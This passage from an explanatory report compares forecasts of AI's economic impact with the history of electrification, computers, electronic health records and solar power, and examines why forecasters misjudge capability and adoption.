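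The faster growth also mostly predates generative AI, according to economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They conclude that generative AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. They did most of the analysis in June 2026. They found clearer effects on investment and on the prices of data center inputs, such as memory chips.

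Furman is a little more positive. He told 冯 that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. If all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gain is roughly 0.14 points a year, about a tenth of Goldman Sachs's figure and twice Acemoglu's. AI would then have already delivered three quarters of the gain that Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. The comparison is inexact, because Furman's estimate covers labor productivity and may include the effect of extra equipment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees with Furman. He told the same reporter in July that total factor productivity did not explain the growth of 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in 2026.

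The latest official data are stronger than the figures Mihov had. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is four times the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted, so these statistics can't show whether he was right. They could show an effect as large as the one Goldman Sachs predicted, if it lasted for several years and little else affecting productivity changed.

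Gains from AI may appear in individual industries before they appear in the whole economy. Productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Gains would be expected there first because programmers were early users. In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour fell 0.1% in the year to the third quarter. However, the information sector also includes companies that sell AI, and their fast-growing revenue could raise its productivity even if their customers gained nothing.

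### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Researchers will be able to check the finance chiefs' forecasts for 2026 first, if they survey the same firms again and compare the expected gains with revenue per worker. METR's respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. Researchers can check that forecast only by asking people again, unless someone finds a way to measure value directly.

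The executives' forecast in Yotzov and colleagues' study runs to about the end of 2028. Economists' forecasts for 2025–29 can be checked in 2030, and Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends in the mid-2030s. Goldman Sachs's estimate has no fixed end date because its ten-year period starts only when adoption is widespread. Measures of adoption in 2026 range from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten, so a defender of the estimate could say that the period has not yet begun.

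Even when these dates arrive, the growth rate alone won't show whether the gains from AI matched the forecasts. The economists' overall forecast for labor productivity growth in 2025–29 was 2.0% a year, and their forecast for the moderate scenario was 2.5%. Growth in the past year was 2.4%, closer to the second figure, but a recession, an investment boom or a fall in immigration could change it by as much as the 0.5-point gap between the two forecasts. The rapid-scenario forecast of 3.3% is even harder to check, because it can be tested only if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030.

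## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Economists who expect slow gains from AI often compare it to electricity and computers. American factories first ran machines on electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers were common in offices by the mid-1980s, but national productivity figures improved only in the late 1990s. The usual explanation is that firms had to reorganize their work before either technology could raise productivity. Recent research on factories supports part of that explanation, but suggests that most factories also had to wait for cheap power.

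### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). He pointed out that the first light bulbs and power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessor was in 1990. Only 3% of homes had electric light in 1900, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

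*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) traces what happened inside the factories, using what engineers of the time wrote and said. In the nineteenth-century factories it describes, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine by turning metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

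At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Wires could bring power from a distant river, so owners had more choice about where to build, but work on the factory floor stayed the same.

During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. This let a factory shut down one department while the rest kept working. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

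The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine. Once the overhead shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and install cranes to move heavy parts. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker said that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20% or 30% with the same space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who chose to report their experience to other engineers, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

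Engineers were debating unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, by 1895, but Devine concludes that it became the most common method only in the 1920s. It was expensive because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load, and the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had built for belts. Factory owners with working steam engines had little reason to scrap them. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

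The table combines Devine's figures for electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery with his productivity indexes (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per work hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors provided more than half of factories' capacity to drive machinery, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.1% a year over the previous decade. It grew by 5.6% a year during the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for 40 years, rose by half in the 1920s, as one would expect if unit drive let factories get more from the same buildings and machines. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used unit drive, so Devine infers the timing from engineering debates, the design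 of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

Goldschlag cites much lower figures for electrification, with electricity's share of manufacturing horsepower at 9% in 1909 and 53% in 1929. This series probably counts only power bought from utilities. Devine reports that factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909. The other 36%, multiplied by electricity's 25% total share that year, gives the same 9%. A comparison of AI's spread with electricity's could therefore put electricity's halfway point in 1919 or 1929, depending on whether it counts power that factories generated themselves.

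### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so they looked for causes that affected nearly all of manufacturing and identified electrification as one. They argue that factories electrified late mainly because replacing serviceable steam- and water-powered plants was not profitable, and that high investment in the 1920s then led firms to build new ones.

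The other cause they give is the labor market. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended that, and by the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers had a stronger reason to save labor, and they began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. Britain and Japan electrified their factories too, but had smaller surges. In Britain, manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan, it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s.

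Until recently, economists had to study electrification using totals for whole industries, because the Census Bureau's records for individual factories no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, instead used reports that North Carolina's manufacturers filed with the state. He followed 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, while the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Electrified mills were 12% more productive than the others, but better-run mills may have electrified first. To allow for that, he compared how each mill changed after electrifying with how other mills changed over the same period. Electrification still raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%.

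The extra machinery and power explain little of this gain, and the mills did not make better products or run more night shifts. Damron concludes that reorganizing the factory floor was the main source of the gain. Mills that ran only on electricity also produced more per worker than mills that kept steam or water power alongside it. This evidence is weaker because it compares different mills, and those that converted fully may have had better managers.

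A gain of 9% is also small compared with the surge, since manufacturing productivity grew that much in less than two years at the pace of the 1920s. Even if every American factory had electrified during the decade and gained 9%, that would not explain most of the surge. Cotton mills may have gained less than other factories, and Damron's method can't count gains that all mills shared, such as those from better machines. Still, by the estimates he cites for the whole country, electricity accounted for only a quarter to a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s.

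*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a slow reorganization. It covers 156 industries in large urban US counties between 1890 and 1940. Power was difficult to transmit over long distances, so electricity should have helped most in power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants. The paper therefore measures how far power-intensive industries pulled ahead of other industries in counties near a plant, and compares that with the same gap in counties further away.

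Near power plants, output per worker in energy-intensive industries had risen about 4% relative to other industries by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. Within ten years of getting electricity, those industries had also bought more equipment and changed the mix of workers they employed. When the researchers compared industries nationally, without regard to location, they found no gain until 1930, the same long lag that earlier economists had found. They conclude that expensive or unavailable electricity held most factories back, and that factories with cheap power reorganized quickly.

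The gain by 1920 is better established than the gain by 1900. The study's main measure counts hydroelectric plants that existed in 1912, so some counties may have had no plant nearby in 1900. Counting only plants already running in 1900 gives much noisier results, though there is still a gain by 1920.

The price of electricity supports the view that factories were waiting for cheap power. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, just before productivity surged. This explanation overlaps with the view that factories were waiting until it was worth rebuilding, because cheap power also made it worthwhile to build new factories around unit drive. If factories were mainly waiting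 for cheap power, a technology that reaches every office cheaply should raise productivity sooner than electricity did, but it may not if they were waiting until it was worth rebuilding.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox. By David's figures, US total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Output per hour grew by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, while businesses spent heavily on computers. Growth sped up from 1997 and was about 2% a year when David wrote.

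Economists took about 13 years after Solow's remark to agree on what information technology had contributed. Highfill and Samuels (2026) summarize that consensus in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Making and investing in information technology accounted for over a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. Making it was also the main source of total factor productivity growth, and there was little evidence of extra gains spilling over to the firms that used it. Much of the late-1990s rise in productivity therefore came from the industry that built computers, so the rise is weaker evidence of a change in office work than people often assume.

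The 13-year delay before computers showed up in the productivity figures was partly due to how the figures were calculated. In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed how it adds up different goods, which captured the shift toward computers more accurately. In 1999 it began counting software as an investment.

Studies of individual firms found gains earlier. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared large corporations in the 1990s and found that those with more computers earned much more revenue than expected from their equipment and staff, implying a far higher return on computers than on other equipment. But firms that bought many computers also tended to hire more educated staff, retrain workers and reorganize. David reports that most of the extra return disappeared once researchers counted these changes as well. That part of the return had come from complementary investment, which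 is the spending on reorganization, training, data and software that a technology needs before it pays off.

Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen later found a similar link to management in Britain, where workplaces owned by American multinationals got more out of their computers than those owned by other multinationals. The same difference appeared after takeovers. The researchers traced the advantage mainly to stricter American practices in hiring, promoting and rewarding staff.

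David thought the slow gains came from the design of the personal computer as well as from the firms that bought it. In the 1970s companies had bought machines built for one job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. The personal computer replaced them because it could do many things, but it did few of them especially efficiently. Writing a business letter came to involve style sheets, file servers, backups and a support desk, and nobody added up the cost. Owning a computer could cost a company ten times what it had paid for the machine.

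### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment makes measured productivity dip and then rise, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, it takes 10 of them off production to reorganize the firm around a new technology. The reorganization is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output because the firm doesn't sell it. After that, it raises the firm's output by 4 units a year, which is 20% of the 20 units the firm gave up.

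Let Y be the goods the firm makes, L its workers, I the redesign work done that year, and K all the redesign work done in earlier years. Then

measured productivity = Y ÷ L

true productivity = (Y + I) ÷ (L + 0.2K).

The statisticians leave out I, which is an output, and 0.2K, which is an input.

| Year | I | K | Y | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
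| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 and after | 0 | 20 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls in the first two years because the firm is producing something that nobody counts. From the third year it is 4% above its starting level because the firm is using what it produced, which is not counted as an input. True productivity stays the same throughout. The extra four units of output are real, but they are a return on 20 worker-years of earlier effort. A technology that also made the firm more efficient would raise both measured and true productivity.

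The firm gives up 18 units of goods in the first two years and gains four a year afterwards, so it needs another four and a half years to break even. If researchers asked its managers after three years how the new technology had affected output, as researchers have recently asked executives about AI, the managers could truthfully say that it had lowered total output over the three years.

The productivity dip is shallower and longer for a whole economy than for a single firm, because firms start at different times. If a tenth of firms begin the redesign each year, average measured productivity falls by less than 2% and doesn't rise above its starting level until the seventh year. Normal growth of 1% or 2% a year would hide that dip.

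The J-curve alone can't explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. Growth of 5.3% a year compounds to 68% over ten years. At the 20% return in the example, a gain that large would require hidden capital worth more than three years of the factories' entire output.

The J-curve explanation is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can read low productivity as the investment phase and high productivity as the payoff. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade, and said the country was moving into a "harvest phase". He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The same week, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the economic data and thought a J-curve might or might not explain that. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity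 liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports both views.

A better test would measure the hidden investment directly. David describes one attempt, which found that the stock market valued computer-intensive firms far above the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment. The difference could be the value of their reorganized work, or it could be investors' optimism, which ran high in the late 1990s.

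### How far the comparison holds

A rival explanation for the computer paradox is that productivity was growing but the statistics missed it. David tested this by taking a high estimate of how much official price indexes overstate inflation and assuming that the whole error began after 1966, which favors this explanation. Even with this correction, growth slowed by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 before it. The economy had also shifted toward industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, but he calculated that this explained at most 12% of the slowdown. The statistics probably did miss some growth, especially from the many new products, but he found no error large enough to remove the paradox.

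Others objected that computers differ too much from electricity because they spread faster and their prices fell faster. David found that the two spread at fairly similar speeds. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive capacity. Computers took about 18 years to rise between the same percentages as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment, although he extrapolated the last few years.

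David's answer on prices is less convincing. The price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, and the price of electricity fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. But when David compared the two technologies at a similar age, electricity's price was falling by only 1.3% a year, about a sixth as fast as the price of computer services. He replies that firms' ability to reorganize sets the pace, whatever happens to prices. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that price was what held factories back, that reply is weaker for electricity than he thought.

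Some recent technologies have spread much faster than either. The share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010, according to Goldschlag. Industrial robots have spread much more slowly. The first one entered use in 1961, and by 2021 only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used any. People could join a social network with a computer they already owned, while a factory has to buy a robot and rearrange its production around it. Generative AI is closer to social media in this respect, so firms can start using it sooner. But a firm that gives its staff chatbots and keeps its old procedures is in much the same position as a mill that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor.

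The long delays before electricity and computers raised productivity don't by themselves show that people overestimate adoption. That would also require people at the time to have expected shorter delays, and productivity statistics don't measure expectations. For example, a factory owner who predicted in 1885 that electric power would take 40 years to transform manufacturing would have been about right.

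## Did forecasts of earlier technologies err in the same directions?

Forecasts of earlier technologies did not consistently underestimate capability and overestimate adoption. This can be checked only with recorded predictions that someone later scored. In the 1960s, two prominent forecasters expected too much of most fields outside electronics. In the 2010s, experts and modelers expected too little of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and the leading energy agency greatly underestimated how many solar panels the world would install. The case that best fits the adoption half of the claim is a 2005 forecast of what American health care could save with electronic records. Even in that case, most hospitals adopted the records roughly on schedule, but the savings did not appear.

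### Two sets of twentieth-century predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true by the 1970s. Predictions about the effects of technical change were significantly less accurate than predictions of the change itself. Experts did no better in their own field than other people.

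This supports the idea that what people will do with a technology is harder to foresee than the technology itself. It doesn't show that forecasters expected effects too soon, because a prediction can fail in either direction. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had leaned strongly toward expecting too much or too little change, one kind should have failed more often.

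The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It names 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

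In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while forecasts in all the other fields, including health, materials and aerospace, did far worse. He suggests that computing was easier to predict because its trends lasted for decades.

Kahn and Wiener's worst mistakes were mostly about capability. They expected people to be able to hibernate for months and the military to have cheap, effective defenses against ballistic missiles. One of their four best-rated forecasts, the "pervasive business use of computers", was about adoption. This is nearly the opposite of underestimating capability and overestimating adoption, although the 33-year horizon gave firms plenty of time to adopt computers.

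The economist John Kay judged the list similarly in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 in transport, drugs and new materials would have expected far more than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. He also noted that automated department stores had become feasible but people did not want them.

A list like this can hardly reveal an underestimate. A forecast that satellites will broadcast to homes by 2000 is right whether that happens in 1975 or in 1999, and leaving out something important doesn't count as an error. Nearly every error that Albright's judges could find was therefore an overestimate.

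Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds as high as five to one in favor, or about 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each of the first 100 was more likely than that. But he points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items, so it is hard to say whether anyone could have done better.

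A later test used sales instead of expert judgment. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. After 10 to 15 years, only four had passed $10 billion in sales. This suggests the magazine overestimated adoption, but it had never predicted a sales figure. The study's comparison with Kahn and Wiener, who got more than 40% right, is also unfair to the magazine, because an innovation on their list could succeed with sales far below $10 billion.

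### What electronic health records were supposed to save

In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimated what US health care could save by replacing paper records with electronic ones. They estimated that 20% to 25% of hospitals and 15% to 20% of doctors' offices had already adopted electronic records. They scaled up published evidence of savings, such as shorter hospital stays and less paperwork for nurses, to the whole country, then simulated the spread of electronic records over 10 and 15 years.

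At 90% adoption, they estimated that greater efficiency could save $77 billion a year. Fewer errors with drugs could save another $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion in doctors' offices:

77 + 1 + 3.5 = $81.5 billion a year.

Some studies had found that electronic records saved nothing or made things worse. Hillestad and colleagues attributed those results to systems that hospitals had set up badly or not yet learned to use, which probably raised their estimate of the savings. But they also made cautious choices, leaving out nursing homes and any reduction in malpractice costs. They described the savings as "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen" if providers connected their systems, used them well and changed how they worked.

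They also saw why providers might hesitate. Hospitals and doctors would pay for the systems, while insurers would receive most of the savings, and a hospital that kept patients healthier would lose income. In *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad (2008) told a Senate committee that wide adoption was necessary for better care but would not be enough.

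Few readers seem to have kept those conditions in mind. The estimate helped win support for federal spending on electronic records, and in 2009 Congress put billions of dollars into them. McKnight's, which covers the care industry, reported that Cerner, which sells such systems, helped pay for RAND's study.

Two other RAND researchers went back to the forecast in 2013. Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, found that care was only slightly better or more efficient, if at all. They went through the conditions and concluded that the health system had met none of them:

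- **Wide adoption:** only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic system.
- **Connected systems:** rival vendors' products did not exchange records, and providers had little reason to buy ones that did.
- **Effective use:** many clinicians found the software hard to use, partly because vendors did not treat them as the main customer.
- **Changes in care:** most insurers still paid for each service, so vendors designed their products largely around billing.

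The focus on billing may even have raised costs. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) cites a New York Times analysis that found hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, in 2010 than in 2005. Part of the increase came from hospitals changing the billing codes for emergency patients, which electronic records make easier.

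Kellermann and Jones also noted that yearly health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. That is a poor test of the forecast, which was about savings compared with what the country would otherwise have spent. Spending was rising by about $100 billion a year, so even the full $81 billion in savings would have offset less than one year's increase. They also judged the forecast about eight years into a process that RAND had expected to take 10 to 15. The lack of clear gains in studies of the systems themselves is better evidence.

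They blamed the missing savings on how companies designed the systems and how providers used them, not on the 2005 analysis, and thought the savings should appear once the conditions are in place. But this explanation makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, because a defender could always say that a hospital with no savings had used its system badly.

The adoption RAND assumed did arrive. Its 10-to-15-year schedule implied that the share of providers with electronic records would reach 90% between 2015 and 2020. According to the US government's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), hospitals passed 90% between 2016 and 2018. Doctors' offices passed it between 2022 and 2024, up to four years after the end of RAND's range.

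Government money explains much of this. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* describes a study that compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for federal payments for adopting electronic records with 851 that were not. The study concluded that the $21 billion in payments caused the rapid adoption. Before the payments, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have risen from 16% in 2010 to 90% in about 2033. Growth might have sped up without the payments, as it does in the early part of an S-shaped curve, but probably not to the 15 points a year seen from 2010 to 2014.

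RAND's forecast therefore helped bring about the adoption it assumed, so it is a weak test of whether forecasters overestimate adoption. It is a much better example of people overestimating what organizations will gain from adopting a technology, as they did with office computers.

### Energy costs

Cost is the closest equivalent to a capability score for an energy technology, because solar panels all do the same job and differ mainly in how cheaply they do it. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made the projections with the large computer models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

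Solar systems became about 80% cheaper over the decade. At the average projected rate, they would have become 23% cheaper, and an 80% fall would have taken about 60 years.

A simple rule called Wright's law did much better. It relates the cost C of a product to Q, the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−w),

where C₀ and Q₀ are the cost and total production at some starting date. If w is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. Someone used this rule in 2010 to forecast solar costs in 2020, and Way and colleagues found that forecast far more accurate than any that the climate modelers or the International Energy Agency made at the time.

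Many of the climate models used Wright's law too, but their designers added limits. Some set a floor on cost, and solar power has repeatedly become cheaper than those floors. Others capped how fast companies could install panels. The modelers needed some limit, because otherwise falling costs and rising sales would reinforce each other and the model would project implausibly fast growth. But they had little evidence about where to set it, and every such limit makes a forecast more pessimistic.

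Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies and made their own with four statistical methods, using only data from before each forecast date. They compared both with actual costs in 2019. Actual costs fell within the statistical ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges. But both approaches were generally too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

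Those five misses are not independent. Meng and colleagues think that government support for clean energy and changes in the market lowered costs across the whole sector, so one surprise may explain most of them. If so, part of the error came from underestimating deployment. Governments and buyers ordered more equipment than forecasters had expected, so manufacturers gained more experience and costs fell faster.

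The table compares forecasts of capability or cost with outcomes. The battery figures come from *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* and the wind figures from *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Gambhir and colleagues (2021) describe the error in nuclear power forecasts.

| Technology | Forecast | Outcome | Expected progress was |
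|---|---|---|---|
| Human hibernation | Very likely by 2000 (made in 1967) | Did not happen | Too fast |
| Computers and communication | Very likely by 2000 (made in 1967) | About 80% of the forecasts came true | Mostly right |
| Nuclear power | Falling costs | Costs rose | Too fast |
| Solar power systems | Costs fall 2.6% a year, 2010–2020 | Costs fell 15% a year | Too slow |
| Wind power | Experts' forecasts in 2015 | Costs fell much faster, and by 2020 experts had halved their forecasts for 2050 | Too slow |
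| Battery packs | About $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050 | Reached in 2024 | Too slow |

The battery forecast was 26 years too late, but it is a curve fitted to about 1,100 expert forecasts that varied widely, so some of them were much closer.

### Solar installation

In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 *World Energy Outlook*, the world would install fewer solar panels each year until 2035, when it would add about 90 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2024 the world added 593 gigawatts.

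In a 2025 article in pv magazine, three researchers at LUT University in Finland described their review of every edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. They found that the agency's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but that it had consistently underestimated solar power. The fastest yearly solar growth in any scenario, 657 gigawatts in 2040, was only slightly above the actual growth in 2024. The researchers argue for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the figures are public.

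The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey tried to explain the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then drew a roughly flat line from there. He thinks the IEA modeled government policy as almost the only reason to install panels, so growth would stop unless policies became stronger. But solar panels get 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of total production. Even flat yearly sales would eventually double the total twice, making panels 36% to 44% cheaper, which should attract more buyers.

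A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) summarized the agency's answer as a claim that its outlook is not a forecast. RAND said much the same about its savings estimate, as did Kahn and Wiener about their book. The distinction is legitimate, because a scenario shows what follows from its assumptions. But governments and companies plan with these scenarios, so a main scenario that errs in the same direction for over a decade misleads them even if its publisher doesn't call it a forecast.

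The IEA also publishes short-term projections that it calls forecasts. In 2021, it forecast nearly 40% more renewable growth for that year than it had in May 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). It had assumed in 2020 that the pandemic would hold back construction for longer than it did.

In October 2025, however, the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025–30 by 5%, or 248 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It also cut its outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter, citing policy changes, supply problems and rising costs. If the new figures are right, its 2024 forecast was too high.

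| Technology | Forecast of deployment | Outcome | Expected deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business computers | Pervasive by 2000 (made in 1967) | Came true | Right |
| Electronic records in hospitals | 90% between 2015 and 2020 | 88% in 2016, 98% in 2018 | Right, with federal payments |
| Electronic records in doctors' offices | 90% between 2015 and 2020 | 82% in 2020, 91% in 2024 | Too fast |
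| Solar panels | About 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | 593 gigawatts in 2024 | Too slow |

### How far the pattern extends

In these cases, the direction of the error depended more on the technology than on whether the forecast was about capability or adoption. Forecasters underestimated mass-produced devices, such as solar panels and batteries, and overestimated nuclear power and most of the ambitious projects of the 1960s. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were also too high, which suggests that not every clean technology outpaces its forecasts, as solar did.

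Solar power is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating deployment, but it is weak evidence about organizational adoption, because a household with solar panels uses electricity as it did before. A hospital that replaces its paper records has to change how its staff order drugs, write notes and hand over patients. Electronic records are therefore a closer comparison for AI in offices. They support the claim that people overestimate how soon organizations will benefit from a technology, which is narrower than the asymmetry. But they are a single case, and it is famous because the savings did not appear.

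The choice of which technologies to study can also reverse the apparent direction of the error. Suppose forecasters expect the costs of 100 new technologies to fall by 5% a year. Ten of them fall by 15% a year and the other 90 don't fall at all. The average fall is 1.5%, so the forecasts were too optimistic overall. But if researchers study only the ten that became important, every forecast they check will seem far too pessimistic.

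Something similar probably affects the energy studies. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and that carbon capture has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Researchers score forecasts where they have records of actual costs, and technologies that never reached the market have none. Meng and colleagues could compare forecasts with outcomes for only six technologies.

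People also remember forecasts for their errors. The chart comparing the IEA's solar projections with actual outcomes is famous among energy researchers, but the agency's accurate projections of energy demand are not. Well-known examples are therefore a biased test of the asymmetry, because they overrepresent large misses in whichever direction makes the better story.

Hindsight also affects the scoring. Albright's judges agreed most about plain forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A judge who knows how the century turned out can find something that fits a vague forecast, or decide that nothing does. Wise had to make a similar judgment in the 1970s when he counted predictions that were still on their way to coming true.

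## What makes forecasters err on capability and on adoption?

Forecasters underestimated AI capability mostly because they based their growth rates on slower years and because new training methods arrived after they had answered. The best-known explanation is that people cannot grasp exponential growth, but this probably accounts for less of the error among those who follow AI closely. Forecasters overestimate adoption because they judge each step inside an organization to be likely and forget that all the steps have to succeed. Some of these causes affect both kinds of forecast, which may be why solar power and AI revenue did not fit the pattern.

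### Extending a doubling series as a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. People tend to underestimate such growth, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the worst cases, they project linear growth, adding the same amount each period.

A straight-line forecast soon falls far behind exponential growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it was 40 minutes a year earlier. A straight line through those two points adds 280 minutes a year and reaches 600 minutes in November 2026, while continued doubling reaches 2,560.

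| Time after the start | Straight line | Doubling every four months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 1 |
| One year | 10 hours | 43 hours | 4 |
| Two years | 15 hours | 341 hours | 23 |

After two years, the straight line gives less than two working days, while the doubling series gives more than eight working weeks. Drawing the line through only the last four months, when growth was fastest, would raise its forecast to 21 hours. By November 2026, the best model METR had measured could finish tasks about a working week long, close to the 43 hours in the table.

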